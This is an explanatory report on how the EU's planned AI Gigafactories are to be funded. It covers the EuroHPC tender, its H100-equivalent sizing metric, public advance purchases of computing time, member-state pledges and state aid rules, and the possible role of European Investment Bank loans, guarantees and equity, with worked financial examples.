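# The European Investment Bank and private co-investment in EU AI Gigafactories

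## What AI Gigafactories are and how their funding was first planned

AI Gigafactories are very large computing centres for training and running artificial intelligence models. The European Union wants private companies to build and operate them in its member states, with public support. None is running yet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the plan in February 2025, and the tender for up to seven centres opened on 30 July 2026. Under the plan, groups of companies and investors own the centres and raise the capital. The EU and national governments buy part of the computing time in advance, and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, advises and may provide loans.

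The European Commission justifies the centres by pointing to Europe's lack of large-scale computing, which it describes on its project page as a "major bottleneck" for Europe's ability to compete. It wants researchers, public authorities and small firms, as well as large industry, to have access to the new machines.

### Size, and how the EU measures it

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rulebook for bidders, describe an AI Gigafactory as a facility that can support a very large AI model at every stage from development to large-scale inference (running the finished model for its users). Besides chips, a bidder has to supply storage, fast networks, secure cloud access, support services, and enough electricity for an IT load of 120 megawatts in a medium-sized centre or 150 megawatts in a large one.

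To qualify legally as a Gigafactory, a centre must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful of the EU's existing AI Factories. The EU has 19 AI Factories and 13 outposts known as antennas, and they offer free support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Public money funds much of the AI Factory programme, whereas a Gigafactory must rely mainly on income from paying customers. The tender uses JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents, as its benchmark. Three to four times that capacity is 72,000 to 96,000, and the tender sets the minimum at 75,000 for a medium-sized Gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one.

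An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that several newer generations have since overtaken. Counting plain chips would make little sense when one bidder may offer old processors and another new ones that do several times the work. So EuroHPC JU gives each model an index score, with the H100 at 1.00, and multiplies the number of chips by the score. The newer the chip, the fewer a centre needs:

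| Chip | Index score | Chips needed for 75,000 H100-equivalents | Chips needed for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | about 22,500 | about 29,900 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 4.55 | about 16,500 | about 22,000 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 7.26 | about 10,300 | about 13,800 |

The scores come from manufacturers' specifications and not from timed training runs. For each number format *p* in which a chip can calculate, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, the method combines the chip's computing speed with the speed at which its memory can supply data:

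$$P_p = \frac{1}{\dfrac{f}{I_p \times BW} + \dfrac{1}{C_p}}$$

*C* is computing speed, *BW* is memory bandwidth, *I* is the number of operations per byte fetched, and *f* is a fixed factor of 0.001 that accounts for how chips store and reuse data. The lower of the two speeds has the greater influence on the result. The index score is a weighted sum over all the formats, divided by the H100's total of 501.08.

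The 4-bit formats account for 22.5% of the total weight, and a chip that cannot use a format scores zero for it. The H100 has no native support for 4-bit floating-point numbers, so part of the newer chips' lead comes from work Nvidia did not design it to do. A user who trains models in 16-bit formats would see a smaller gap. EuroHPC JU concedes that any such metric involves compromises, but requires all bidders to use this one.

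Because the tender counts chips in H100-equivalents, its minimum is lower than the early announcements suggested. In February 2025 the Commission spoke of around 100,000 "last-generation" chips per centre, meaning the newest. 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which score 3.44 each, would come to 344,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what the tender requires of a large Gigafactory. Bidders may build beyond the minimum and gain points for scale, but they get no extra EU money for it. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the minimum at 100,000 cutting-edge chips for every centre, but that number applies to only three of the seven and is measured in H100-equivalents.

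### The bodies involved

The Commission started the initiative and speaks for it, but the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC, or EuroHPC JU in its own documents) runs the tender. EuroHPC pools money from the EU and participating countries for supercomputers, and has put 12 into service so far. Its Governing Board chooses the winning bids with the help of independent experts, and EuroHPC signs the contracts for itself and for the states that are buying.

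National governments are the second source of public money. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, eighteen EU members have signed the joint procurement agreement, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. National funding for each Gigafactory must at least match the EU's share. In guidance issued before the tender, EuroHPC JU explained that a government must promise its contribution before it knows which project will win, and that governments have no role in the evaluation. If no project on its territory wins, a government no longer has to contribute.

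The bidders are consortia of companies, investors and public bodies, which sometimes set up a joint company to build, own and run a centre. The EIB Group, which consists of the EIB and the European Investment Fund, is not a party to the contracts for computing time. It could help finance the consortia, which have to raise billions before they have anything to sell.

### From InvestAI to the tender

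Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, aiming to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. In EU usage, the word covers money that the EU hopes to get invested, much of it belonging to others. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) described a new €20 billion European fund, included in that total, to finance four Gigafactories.

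The text of the announcement was more cautious than the headline. The Commission's initial contribution was to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and member states could add money from their regional (cohesion) funds. The EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors inside a layered fund, and the Gigafactories would receive a mix of grants and equity. Under the tender that followed 17 months later, public bodies buy computing time instead of providing grants or equity.

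On 9 April 2025 the Commission and EuroHPC invited expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By the closing date of 20 June they had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The respondents expected to buy at least three million of the latest processors in total, the Commission reported in *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion, but added, "It does not mean that all of them will materialise" (Euronews, 2025).

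Her caution was justified, because the expressions of interest did not commit the companies to invest or the Commission to support them. Eunews (2025) quoted Virkkunen as saying that the submissions were not formal applications and would feed a "non-binding list of potential candidates". Heise's *76 interested parties want to build AI gigafactories in the EU* overstated the commitment by saying that the parties had "pledged" the €230 billion.

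The sum is an unreliable measure of available finance for two further reasons. The 76 proposals covered 60 sites, so some presumably competed for the same site, and the total counts each of them in full. The proposals also averaged about 40,000 processors each (three million divided by 76), well short of the 100,000 in the Commission's model. The exercise did show that many firms were interested enough to submit a proposal, at a stage when doing so required little of them.

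The European Commission's announcement of June 2025 and EuroHPC's page *AI Gigafactories Consultations* both put the number of proposals at 76. Some later accounts, including the Commission's current project page and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, give 77 without explaining the extra one. The lower figure is better supported, and the difference does not affect the financing.

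The Commission had hoped to open the formal call in the last quarter of 2025, but EuroHPC first needed a legal mandate for AI Gigafactories. Digital Policy Alert's timeline dates the proposal for this mandate to 15 July 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 16 January 2026 as *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), and it came into force four days later. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation allowed public support either as a direct contribution to the cost of the computing equipment or as a guaranteed purchase of computing time of equivalent value. The guidance from EuroHPC JU let each bidder choose between the two, but the later tender offered only the guaranteed purchase.

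While the regulation was on its way, the Commission and the EIB Group signed a memorandum in December 2025 on supporting the projects. The press coverage of that signing contains the clearest early statement of who was to pay. About 70% of the money would come from private investors and 30% from public sources, reported Armangau, in *European Investment Bank Group backs Commission's AI gigafactory plan*, and the whole €20 billion would build four to five centres. (The summary line above the same article speaks of "€20 billion in public funding", which the article itself contradicts.)

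EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026 for four medium-sized and three large centres. The total had risen to seven because of strong interest in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC plans to select the winners in early 2027, and they must start operating within 18 months of signature. The deadline for bids was originally 12 November 2026. It is now 3 December for the large centres and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones, because some governments needed longer to get the money for the medium-sized centres through their national budgets, as EuroHPC explains in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

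### Two meanings of €20 billion

The meaning of the €20 billion figure changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it was the total public and private funding for all the centres. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU used it for private investment alone, saying that public purchases would help to unlock "more than €20 billion" from companies and investors. Public funding of up to €10 billion from the EU and the member states is additional.

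| | Plan as reported in 2025 | Tender of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of centres | four to five | up to seven |
| Private money | about €14 billion (70%) | more than €20 billion (about 67%) |
| Public money | about €6 billion (30%) | up to €10 billion (about 33%) |
| Total | €20 billion | about €30 billion |
| Total per centre | €4–5 billion | about €4.3 billion |

The euro amounts for 2025 come from applying the 70/30 split to the total, and the percentages for 2026 come from dividing the two headline sums. The total grew because the number of centres grew. The public share rose by only about three percentage points, and the cost per centre hardly changed, remaining consistent with the tender documents' estimate of at least €4–5 billion each. The €20 billion of 2025 and the €20 billion of 2026 are different sums, and confusing them would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that private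 investors have agreed to pay for everything or that the public contribution is new.

The €10 billion in public funding is a ceiling, with €5 billion coming from the EU and at least as much from the participating states. Only €1 billion of the EU's share comes from its current budget, and the rest depends on a post-2027 budget that the EU has yet to adopt. The €20 billion in private funding is an expected amount, and there is no list of investors who would provide it.

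The two also cannot be added together as a construction budget. The grants and equity in the 2025 plan would have put public money into the centres during construction. Under the tender, public payments begin only when a centre is ready to operate, so a consortium has to finance the full cost of the first building phase itself, including the part that public customers will later cover through their purchases.

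## How the EU and member states pay by buying computing time in advance

The two forms of public support in Regulation 2026/150 differ mainly in when public bodies pay. They can make an upfront payment to help buy the equipment, or they can make an advance purchase, often called off-take, in which they promise before construction to buy computing time and pay for it once the centre is running.

### Why only the advance purchase is left

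EuroHPC JU said in its guidance before the tender that it would evaluate both models equally. Under either model, the EU and the states would receive a share of the centre's capacity for five years. An upfront payment could cover chips, storage, networking, racks, cooling and software, but not the building. Purchase payments would run for about five years, the usual period for writing off such equipment.

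Money that comes later is worth less to a company that has to borrow in the meantime. The guidance therefore provided for larger purchase payments to reflect the project's cost of capital, which is the average return its lenders and shareholders require. At an assumed 8% a year, €400 million on opening day is worth as much as €487 million paid in equal quarterly instalments over five years. A consortium could also ask for part of the purchase money early if it provided a bank guarantee.

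The tender is less generous. It sets a fixed maximum for the EU's purchases from each centre, and payments start only when the centre is ready to operate. At the same 8% discount rate, €400 million in quarterly instalments is worth about €329 million on opening day, and about €293 million at contract signature 18 months earlier.

It is not clear why EuroHPC JU dropped the upfront payment, though procurement law probably contributed. EuroHPC JU's 2025 discussion draft still put grants of up to 35% first and noted that the state aid rules needed clarifying. By November of that year, the member states had rewritten the proposal to comply with the EU's Financial Regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) based the scheme on an agreement between EuroHPC and governments to procure computing time jointly. A purchase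 fits that framework more easily than a contribution to someone else's equipment. But EuroHPC JU was not legally required to drop the upfront payment, because the final regulation and the guidance written under it kept both options.

Public bodies that pay after delivery also cannot lose money on a centre that never opens, and a single model makes bids easier to compare, since EuroHPC JU scores them partly on the price per chip-hour. Under the tender, the public role should be limited to that of an anchor customer, a large buyer whose long-term contract gives the centre predictable income. The change came before the launch. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of non-binding slides from 16 June, already showed public money being paid only after acceptance of the finished installation.

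### The two lots and their ceilings

EuroHPC JU divides the tender into two lots, one for medium-sized centres and one for large ones. Each centre grows in two phases. Phase 1 is a first deployment funded from the current EU budget, and Phase 2 expands the centre to full size.

| | Lot 1 (medium-sized) | Lot 2 (large) | Both lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of centres | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum size of each in Phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
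| Minimum size of each in Phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| EU money per centre, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | |
| EU money per centre, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | |
| EU money for all centres, Phase 1 | €400 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
| EU money for all centres, Phase 2 | up to €1.6 billion | up to €2.4 billion | up to €4 billion |
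| EU and equal state contributions, both phases | up to €4 billion | up to €6 billion | up to €10 billion |

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, counted only about €1 billion of the plan as committed. This is the EU's Phase 1 money, the only EU money that the contracts will legally commit. Before the other €4 billion can be committed, the EU must adopt the 2028–2034 budget and the spending programmes under it, set up a successor to EuroHPC, approve a financing decision and a work programme, and then find the money in each annual budget. The consortium must also have met its Phase 1 obligations.

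Phase 1 centres are smaller than the final plan calls for. A medium-sized one could open with 25,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the JUPITER supercomputer's 24,000. The fifth of the EU's money that is firmly committed would go to centres that have at least 37% of the planned minimum capacity but don't yet have to be full Gigafactories.

The EU may spend no more than the fixed sum or 17% of a project's IT capital cost, whichever is lower. IT capital cost covers chips, memory, storage, networking, racks, the cooling and power equipment that serves them, and the software needed to start up, including the cloud software. It also covers a one-off fibre connection to an internet exchange. The consortium pays for the building, site preparation, general utilities and all running costs.

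The 17% refers to the value of the purchase, not to a share of the machine's capacity. The price of computing time has to cover electricity and staff as well as equipment, so a sum equal to 17% of the equipment cost should buy less than 17% of the capacity. The Council preferred this wording in 2025 because it accounts for running costs and spares the consortia an extra burden.

The 17% limit makes the maximum EU contribution hard for large centres to reach. A consortium can receive the full €1 billion over both phases only if its IT capital cost is at least €5.88 billion (€1 billion divided by 0.17). Yet EuroHPC JU estimates the total investment per Gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, buildings included. If a large centre spent €5 billion on IT alone, the EU could contribute at most €850 million. A medium-sized centre needs €2.94 billion of IT capital cost to receive its full €500 million,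 which fits the estimate more easily. Actual EU spending could therefore fall short of the €5 billion maximum even if the next budget provides everything the Commission hopes for.

### One large centre in Phase 1

The winning consortium first signs two contracts with EuroHPC. The framework contract sets the general terms for 6.5 years, and the first specific contract sets the Phase 1 budget and services. The consortium then has up to 18 months to equip the centre and pass a technical audit. Five years of service and payments begin at acceptance, which the tender calls T0.

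For a large centre, the EU's €200 million and the states' matching €200 million make €400 million, or €80 million a year. According to the June slides, the consortium may claim payment at the end of each quarter for services delivered in that quarter. If it takes the full 18 months and the payments are equal, the public money arrives as follows:

| Months after signature | What happens | Public money received so far |
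|---|---|---|
| 0 | The consortium signs both contracts | €0 |
| 18 | The centre passes its audit and opens (T0) | €0 |
| 21 | The consortium makes its first quarterly claim | €20 million |
| 30 | The first year of service ends | €80 million |
| 78 | The fifth year of service ends | €400 million |

To earn the EU's full €200 million, the centre must have IT capital costs of at least €1.18 billion. The consortium has to raise that sum, plus the cost of the site, before it can claim the first €20 million. After five years, EU and member state payments together would equal 34% of the equipment cost, but the centre would also have had to pay to supply the computing time they bought. The rest of the money has to come from commercial customers.

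If the 17% limit applies to Phase 1 equipment alone, a consortium that builds only the minimum may not spend €1.18 billion, and would then receive less than €200 million from the EU. The €1.18 billion works out at about €29,400 for each of the 40,000 H100-equivalents, or about €134,000 for each Nvidia GB300, which counts as 4.55 H100s. Both figures include a share of the storage, networking, cooling and software.

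How much computing time the public bodies get for €80 million a year depends on the price each consortium proposes in its bid. At an assumed €2 per H100-equivalent hour, they would get 40 million hours a year, about 11% of the 350 million hours that 40,000 H100-equivalents would provide running continuously.

In a large centre, 60% of the computing time that public bodies buy is for managed platforms, on which developers build and train models, and 40% is for finished services such as hosted AI models. In a medium-sized centre, the split is half and half. If public bodies want plain access to the hardware, they still pay the platform price. According to the June slides, they may pass the time on to users or resell it. Their work runs alongside that of commercial customers, and if a public user wants to train a very large model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to reserve one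 large block of chips.

A project with sites in several countries divides the EU's contribution among them. If two sites are full-sized Gigafactories, each receives half. If one is smaller, each site's share is proportional to its number of chips. A site with 40,000 chips would receive €160 million of the EU's €200 million, and a partner site with 10,000 would receive €40 million.

### Who bears the risks

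The consortium bears almost all the cost of delay. It pays interest on the equipment while it waits for the audit, and its chips age before they generate revenue. The five years of public payments start at T0, so a delay within the 18 months postpones them without reducing them. Beyond 18 months, the consortium is in breach of the tender's timetable. The pre-tender guidance warned that failure to complete a funded phase would probably lead to penalties or termination. The public bodies would get their computing time late, but would not have paid for it yet.

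The consortium also bears cost overruns, while the 17% rule lowers the EU's limit if equipment costs less than expected. If the equipment for a large centre costs €1.5 billion instead of €1.18 billion, the EU still pays €200 million. If it costs only €1 billion, the EU's limit drops to €170 million. Bidders must quote a price for the whole contract, and the tender calls for large discounts in return for the "significant financial security" of a public customer. In Phase 2, the price per unit of performance may not exceed the one in the original bid. The June slides mentioned an indexation mechanism for Phase 2 prices, but the tender prevails where the two differ.

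This exposure may be growing. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), a Spanish press article of 19 November, reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which was pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. Higher chip prices would raise the 17% limit, but not the fixed sum above it.

The public contract also leaves some doubt about income. The tender describes payments for services "procured and available", while the slides refer to services delivered, so it is unclear whether a consortium would be paid for hours that public users leave unused. A consortium would want to be paid for reserving the capacity, as an advance purchase normally implies.

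The public buyers and the consortium share the risk that Phase 2 money never arrives. Bidders must present a binding roadmap to full size, but the guidance limits their legal duty to phases that are approved and funded, so a consortium would probably not have to expand without public purchases. It could still lose money on preparations. A large centre needs roughly 20–50 megawatts for its IT equipment in Phase 1 and 150 megawatts in Phase 2. A consortium that secures the land and grid connection for 150 megawatts early would have to fill the spare capacity with commercial work or leave it unused. The EU would have bought time on a centre of perhaps 40,000 H100-equivalents, well below its own legal threshold for a Gigafactory.

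Late funding could also shorten Phase 2 contracts. Once funds are available and Phase 2 formally begins, the consortium has 12 months to expand and must pass another audit. According to the slides, a specific contract can last at most five years and can outlast the framework contract by at most 24 months. If a consortium signs in March 2027, its framework contract expires in September 2033 and its last specific contract must end by September 2035. A Phase 2 contract that starts after September 2030 could therefore not run for the full five years.

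### National pledges and state aid

The states' matching half of the money is not fully settled. Annex 2 of the tender is meant to list what each government will pay, so that bidders know what is available in each country. The version dated 28 July 2026 contained only a promise to add the amounts by the opening date. In September, Open Future described the annex as setting out the states' pledges. Under the rules in the June slides, however, pledges are only indicative at launch and become binding six weeks before bidding closes. For Phase 2, governments give estimates that they can raise later.

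Spain and Portugal appear much closer to matching the EU's contribution in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in October that the two governments had committed €200 million for Phase 1 and that Spain had secured another €50 million for Phase 2. If the €200 million is a joint sum, which the tender allows, it matches the EU's Phase 1 contribution to one large centre. But €50 million is only a sixteenth of the €800 million needed to match the EU's maximum in Phase 2.

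Governments had hoped to pay part of their share from EU recovery funds. The Council's 2025 text allowed this if they transferred the money irrevocably to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, a month after the tender opened. A government whose candidate loses can keep the money it pledged from its ordinary budget, but its recovery money would stay with EuroHPC. That money would go, without an EU contribution, to the same project or to another AI or quantum investment chosen by the government.

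Some of the restrictions on governments come from state aid law. EU law limits the help a member state may give to selected companies, and one test is whether the decision to help can be attributed to that state. EuroHPC JU therefore keeps governments out of the evaluation and tells them not to discuss future bids with particular consortia. In its guidance, it also objects to a government reserving its pledge for projects in a single country, because that would give the government some control over who gets the money.

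The same reasoning discourages governments from paying more than their required match. If the pledges for a territory exceed the EU's contribution, the states reduce them to match it. They may instead use the excess to buy additional computing time, but that part must comply with state aid rules. So although the tender requires states to "at least" match the EU, its normal procedure leads to equal shares.

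### Why the deadline moved

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the gigafactory deadline from the original 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized centres until 4 February 2027, citing unfinished national budget procedures.

The two explanations concern different extensions, and they are compatible. Bidders for a contract this large have good reason to wait until the last days, so the absence of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that they had lost interest. They also had a specific reason to wait, because without a firm national pledge a consortium cannot know whether it will receive half of its public income. With a closing date of 12 November, the pledges should have become binding on 1 October, but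 EuroHPC JU confirmed in a November notice that some governments were still not ready.

In the same notice, EuroHPC JU cancelled all draft and finished tenders in the system, citing technical reasons, and asked bidders to resubmit through new links. It did not say whether any of the cancelled tenders were finished.

The date for the large centres may since have changed again. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported on 30 November that the Commission had extended the call to 30 December, with award decisions still due in early 2027. EuroHPC JU's notice of 5 November gives 3 December, and no official notice has yet confirmed the extension. For the medium-sized centres, the six-week rule would make national pledges binding on 24 December. The June slides allow about seven weeks for evaluation, which suggests an award in late March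 2027 at the earliest. A centre that then used its full 18 months would receive its first public payment around the end of 2028.

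## Advice, loans and risk-sharing from the European Investment Bank Group

The EIB Group could help a consortium through the months between signing its contract and receiving its first public payment, because long-term lending for large projects is the EIB's main business. It has already offered advice to some bidders. In December 2025 it promised only to explore offering loans, and it named no amount.

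### From a statement of support to an advisory service

When von der Leyen launched InvestAI in February 2025, EIB President Nadia Calviño said the Group was "stepping up support for Artificial Intelligence" together with the European Commission. Her statement, as the Commission published it, did not specify an amount or type of finance or mention Gigafactories.

Three months later, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories* (2025), a set of draft slides for its Governing Board, gave the first outline of a role for the Group. The EIB would lend, the European Investment Fund (EIF) would invest in equity through other funds, and the Group as a whole would attract private investors and help consortia make their plans financeable.

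On 4 December 2025, Calviño, Virkkunen and the EIF's deputy chief executive, Merete Clausen, signed a memorandum of understanding to support AI Gigafactories (ERA Portal Austria, *EC and EIB sign Memorandum of Understanding to support AI Gigafactories*, 2025). The European Commission's project page dates the memorandum to 22 October, but the announcement and press reports at the time support the December date. Calviño said that by supporting the centres, "we scale up computing capacity and create the conditions for innovation to thrive".

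The EIB (2025) said that the Group would advise projects through the InvestEU Advisory Hub, the EU's advisory service for investment projects. It was less definite about lending, saying only that the Group would "explore possibilities to supplement the grants with loans". ERA Portal Austria likewise described the advice as preparing for "potential EIB co-financing".

The tender has since replaced those grants with purchases that provide money only after a centre opens, so bidders need loans more than they did under the plan Calviño and Virkkunen were considering.

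| Form of support | Status |
|---|---|
| Advice for a few mature projects | Offered since 16 December 2025 |
| EIB loans | The EIB "will explore" them; bidders may list them as expected support |
| EIF equity, through funds | A possible source of capital in the tender |
| EU-backed guarantees | Part of the 2025 planning |
| Layered fund with EU money taking the first losses | Announced in February 2025, apparently never created |

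It is unclear whether the EIB has begun to appraise a loan for any bidder. Such a loan would normally appear on the bank's published list of projects to be financed. The bank is unlikely to sign a loan before EuroHPC chooses the winners in early 2027, because no bidder will have a public contract to borrow against until then.

### What makes a project bankable

Twelve days after the signing, EuroHPC JU's *European Investment Bank (EIB) Project Advisory Support for AI Gigafactories* (2025) invited consortia to apply for advice before the official call. It restricted the service to "a few mature, well-advanced projects". Applicants needed an established consortium, a well-developed business model, and far-advanced plans for the site, technology and likely customers.

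A lender would also ask about these things. It would want to know which companies will invest their own money and cover cost overruns, whether the site has permits and enough electricity, and whether the chips will arrive on time at a known price. Above all, it would want to know who has agreed to buy the computing time. A project is bankable when the answers are firm enough for the lender to expect repayment even if some things go wrong.

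In the tender, EuroHPC JU asks bidders for documents showing control of the land, agreements for the grid connection, and signed contracts, binding letters of intent or term sheets from investors. Bidders must state their planned ratio of debt to equity and justify their estimated cost of capital with figures from comparable listed companies. They should also recalculate their five-year costs for energy prices 20% higher and lower, late hardware deliveries and different levels of use.

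Lenders may require stronger evidence of demand than the tender does. EuroHPC JU accepts letters of intent and memoranda of understanding, as well as signed contracts. A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige a customer to pay, so a cautious bank would count little or none of the expected income. A consortium could therefore do well in the evaluation but be unable to borrow as much as its financial plan assumes.

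### Loans, guarantees and equity

**A senior loan** provides cash while the centre is being built, and the consortium repays it with interest. "Senior" means that the lender must be repaid before lower-ranking lenders and shareholders, so the shareholders absorb losses first. Suppose a centre costs €1 billion, funded by €400 million of equity and a €600 million senior loan. If it turns out to be worth only €700 million, the shareholders lose €300 million and the lender can still recover its €600 million. The lender bears the risk of losses beyond the shareholders' €400 million. The shareholders mainly bear the risk that customers do not use the centre.

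The EIB can usually lend at attractive rates because it borrows cheaply. According to EIB's *Loans*, the bank matches the length of a loan to the economic life of the project, sometimes more than 30 years. That would help more with a building or a grid connection than with chips, which EuroHPC JU expects owners to write off in about five years.

**A guarantee** is a promise to cover part of a lender's loss, usually for a fee, so that a commercial bank will lend more or charge less. The guarantor supplies no cash upfront. Suppose a bank lends €300 million with a 50% guarantee, the consortium defaults, and the bank recovers €180 million by selling the equipment. The guarantor then pays €60 million, half of the bank's €120 million loss. The *Loans for the private sector* section of the EIB's website lists a guarantee product for project finance called credit enhancement.

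The 2025 slides placed the Group's support under InvestEU, a programme that uses a guarantee from the EU budget to cover part of the losses of the EIB and other public lenders. This lets them finance riskier projects than they otherwise would. The slides listed an increase in InvestEU's capacity among the political steps then under way.

**Equity** is a share of ownership in a company. The EIF would put money into an infrastructure or private equity fund, whose managers would decide whether to invest in a Gigafactory company. Owners have no right to repayment, so they are the first to lose if construction costs rise, computing prices fall or the chips age faster than planned. They also keep the profits if the centre does well. Investing through a fund spreads the EIF's risk over several investments, but the EIF cannot simply direct the money to a winning bidder.

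The tender puts all of this in the "private and repayable" part of the financing, separate from the public purchases. A loan from the EU's own bank could therefore be counted in the part of the budget that officials describe as private. It isn't clear whether the more than €20 billion that EuroHPC expects from companies and investors includes such loans.

### The layered fund that was announced

The fund planned in February 2025 was meant to protect investors more directly. It would have had "shares of different risk and return profiles", with the EU budget reducing the risk for the other partners. In such a fund, the lowest layer of shares absorbs losses first, and each higher layer loses money only once those below it are used up.

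The Commission did not publish the size of the layers, so this example uses an invented fund of €1 billion. The EU provides €200 million for the first-loss layer, public banks provide €300 million for the middle layer and private investors provide €500 million for the top layer.

| Total loss of the fund | EU loses | Public banks lose | Private investors lose | Private loss if all shared equally |
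|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €100 million | €0 | €0 | €50 million |
| €350 million | €200 million | €150 million | €0 | €175 million |
| €600 million | €200 million | €300 million | €100 million | €300 million |

Private investors lose nothing until the fund has lost half its money. This protection can attract pension funds and insurers that would otherwise avoid an untested kind of project. But it also means that taxpayers cover the most likely losses and that investors have less reason to check the projects carefully.

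The Commission appears never to have created this fund. By May 2025, EuroHPC JU's slides described the "InvestAI Facility" as a "coordination framework" for arranging loans and equity project by project, with details still to be defined. The 2026 tender still uses the name, and lets bidders list expected support from the InvestAI Facility and the EIB Group in their financial plans. But the EU money in the tender pays for computing time. Part of that money comes from two of the programmes that were to supply the fund, since EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) names Horizon Europe and Digital Europe among the sources of EuroHPC's budget.

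Advance purchases only partly replace first-loss protection. They guarantee demand for a small part of the centre's capacity, but the EU does not compensate investors if the centre never opens or if commercial customers pay much less than expected.

### How much a lender could lend against the public contract

The public payments for a large centre in Phase 1, €80 million a year for five years, are the most dependable income a consortium would have. A lender would not let it use all of that money for repayments. Lenders normally require income to exceed debt service, meaning interest and repayments together, by a fixed margin. The largest possible loan *D* is then

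$$D = \frac{Y}{c} \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

where *Y* is the yearly income, *c* is the required ratio of income to debt service, *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years.

Assume a ratio of 1.3, an interest rate of 5%, equal payments at the end of each year and no operating costs. None of these terms comes from the EIB. Debt service can then be at most €61.5 million a year (€80 million divided by 1.3), which repays a loan of about €266 million over five years. Less favourable assumptions reduce the loan:

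| Change to the example | Loan supported |
|---|---|
| None | €266 million |
| Interest of 8% instead of 5% | €246 million |
| Required ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.3 | €231 million |
| Operating costs of €20 million a year for the public share | €200 million |
| Whole loan drawn 18 months before opening, with interest added to the debt | €248 million |

A lower EIB interest rate helps modestly. Cutting the rate from 8% to 5% increases the loan by about €20 million, whereas €20 million a year in electricity and staff costs reduces it by €66 million.

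The consortium earns the full EU contribution only if the equipment for such a centre costs at least €1.18 billion. A loan of €266 million would cover 23% of that. The consortium would have to raise the other €910 million (approximately), plus the cost of the site, from its shareholders or by borrowing against income from other customers.

### The EIB's own limits

EIB loans usually cover no more than 50% of a project's cost and normally start at €25 million. Both large companies and companies set up for a single project can apply. A loan for half of the €1.18 billion in equipment would be €590 million. On the same assumptions as before, repaying it in five years would take about €177 million a year in income after operating costs. The public contract would supply at most €80 million of that, so commercial customers would have to provide at least €97 million. Income is therefore likely to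 limit the loan before the EIB's 50% rule does.

A consortium could borrow more if its parent companies promised to repay the loan from their other business. The EIB has made very large sums available to established companies. For example, it announced what it called an "unprecedented" €3 billion for research and development at the aircraft maker Airbus, beginning with a €1 billion loan (EIB, 2026). A new company with one unfinished data centre is a much riskier borrower than Airbus.

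At full size, a Gigafactory costing €4–5 billion could in theory receive €2–2.5 billion from the EIB, and all seven centres about €15 billion. The EIB Group (2025) set a financing target of €100 billion for 2026, covering areas from social infrastructure to defence. The Group could probably afford loans for seven Gigafactories, since they would be spread over several years, but they would concentrate a lot of money in one new type of project. The EIB usually finances investments made over up to three years. Phase 1 fits within that limit, but Phase 2 might need a separate loan once the next EU budget is in place.

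When the EIB announced the memorandum, it mentioned TechEU, one of the Group's larger technology programmes. TechEU aims to mobilise €250 billion by 2027 for AI infrastructure, start-ups and growing companies, but the EIB did not reserve any of that sum for Gigafactories in the announcement. EIB's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026) concerns investment in fast-growing technology companies, not computing centres.

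### Who judges the bidders' finances

Under Regulation 2026/150, EuroHPC's Governing Board must appoint an "accredited financial institution" to help evaluate the bids. Under the tender, three to six financial experts from such an institution assess whether each project is viable and advise on it. EuroHPC JU's description of the panel does not name the institution.

The EIB Group's advice could decide the outcome of a bid. Financial feasibility makes up 40% of the quality score, which is half of the final score, so it counts for 20% overall. EuroHPC JU also rejects any bid that scores below 60 out of 100 for financial feasibility, however good its technology or prices.

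The EIB would be an obvious candidate for evaluator, given its experience with large projects. The tender's reference to the EIB's method for appraising investments is weak evidence that the bank also has this role, because it appears in a passage about possible EIB loans.

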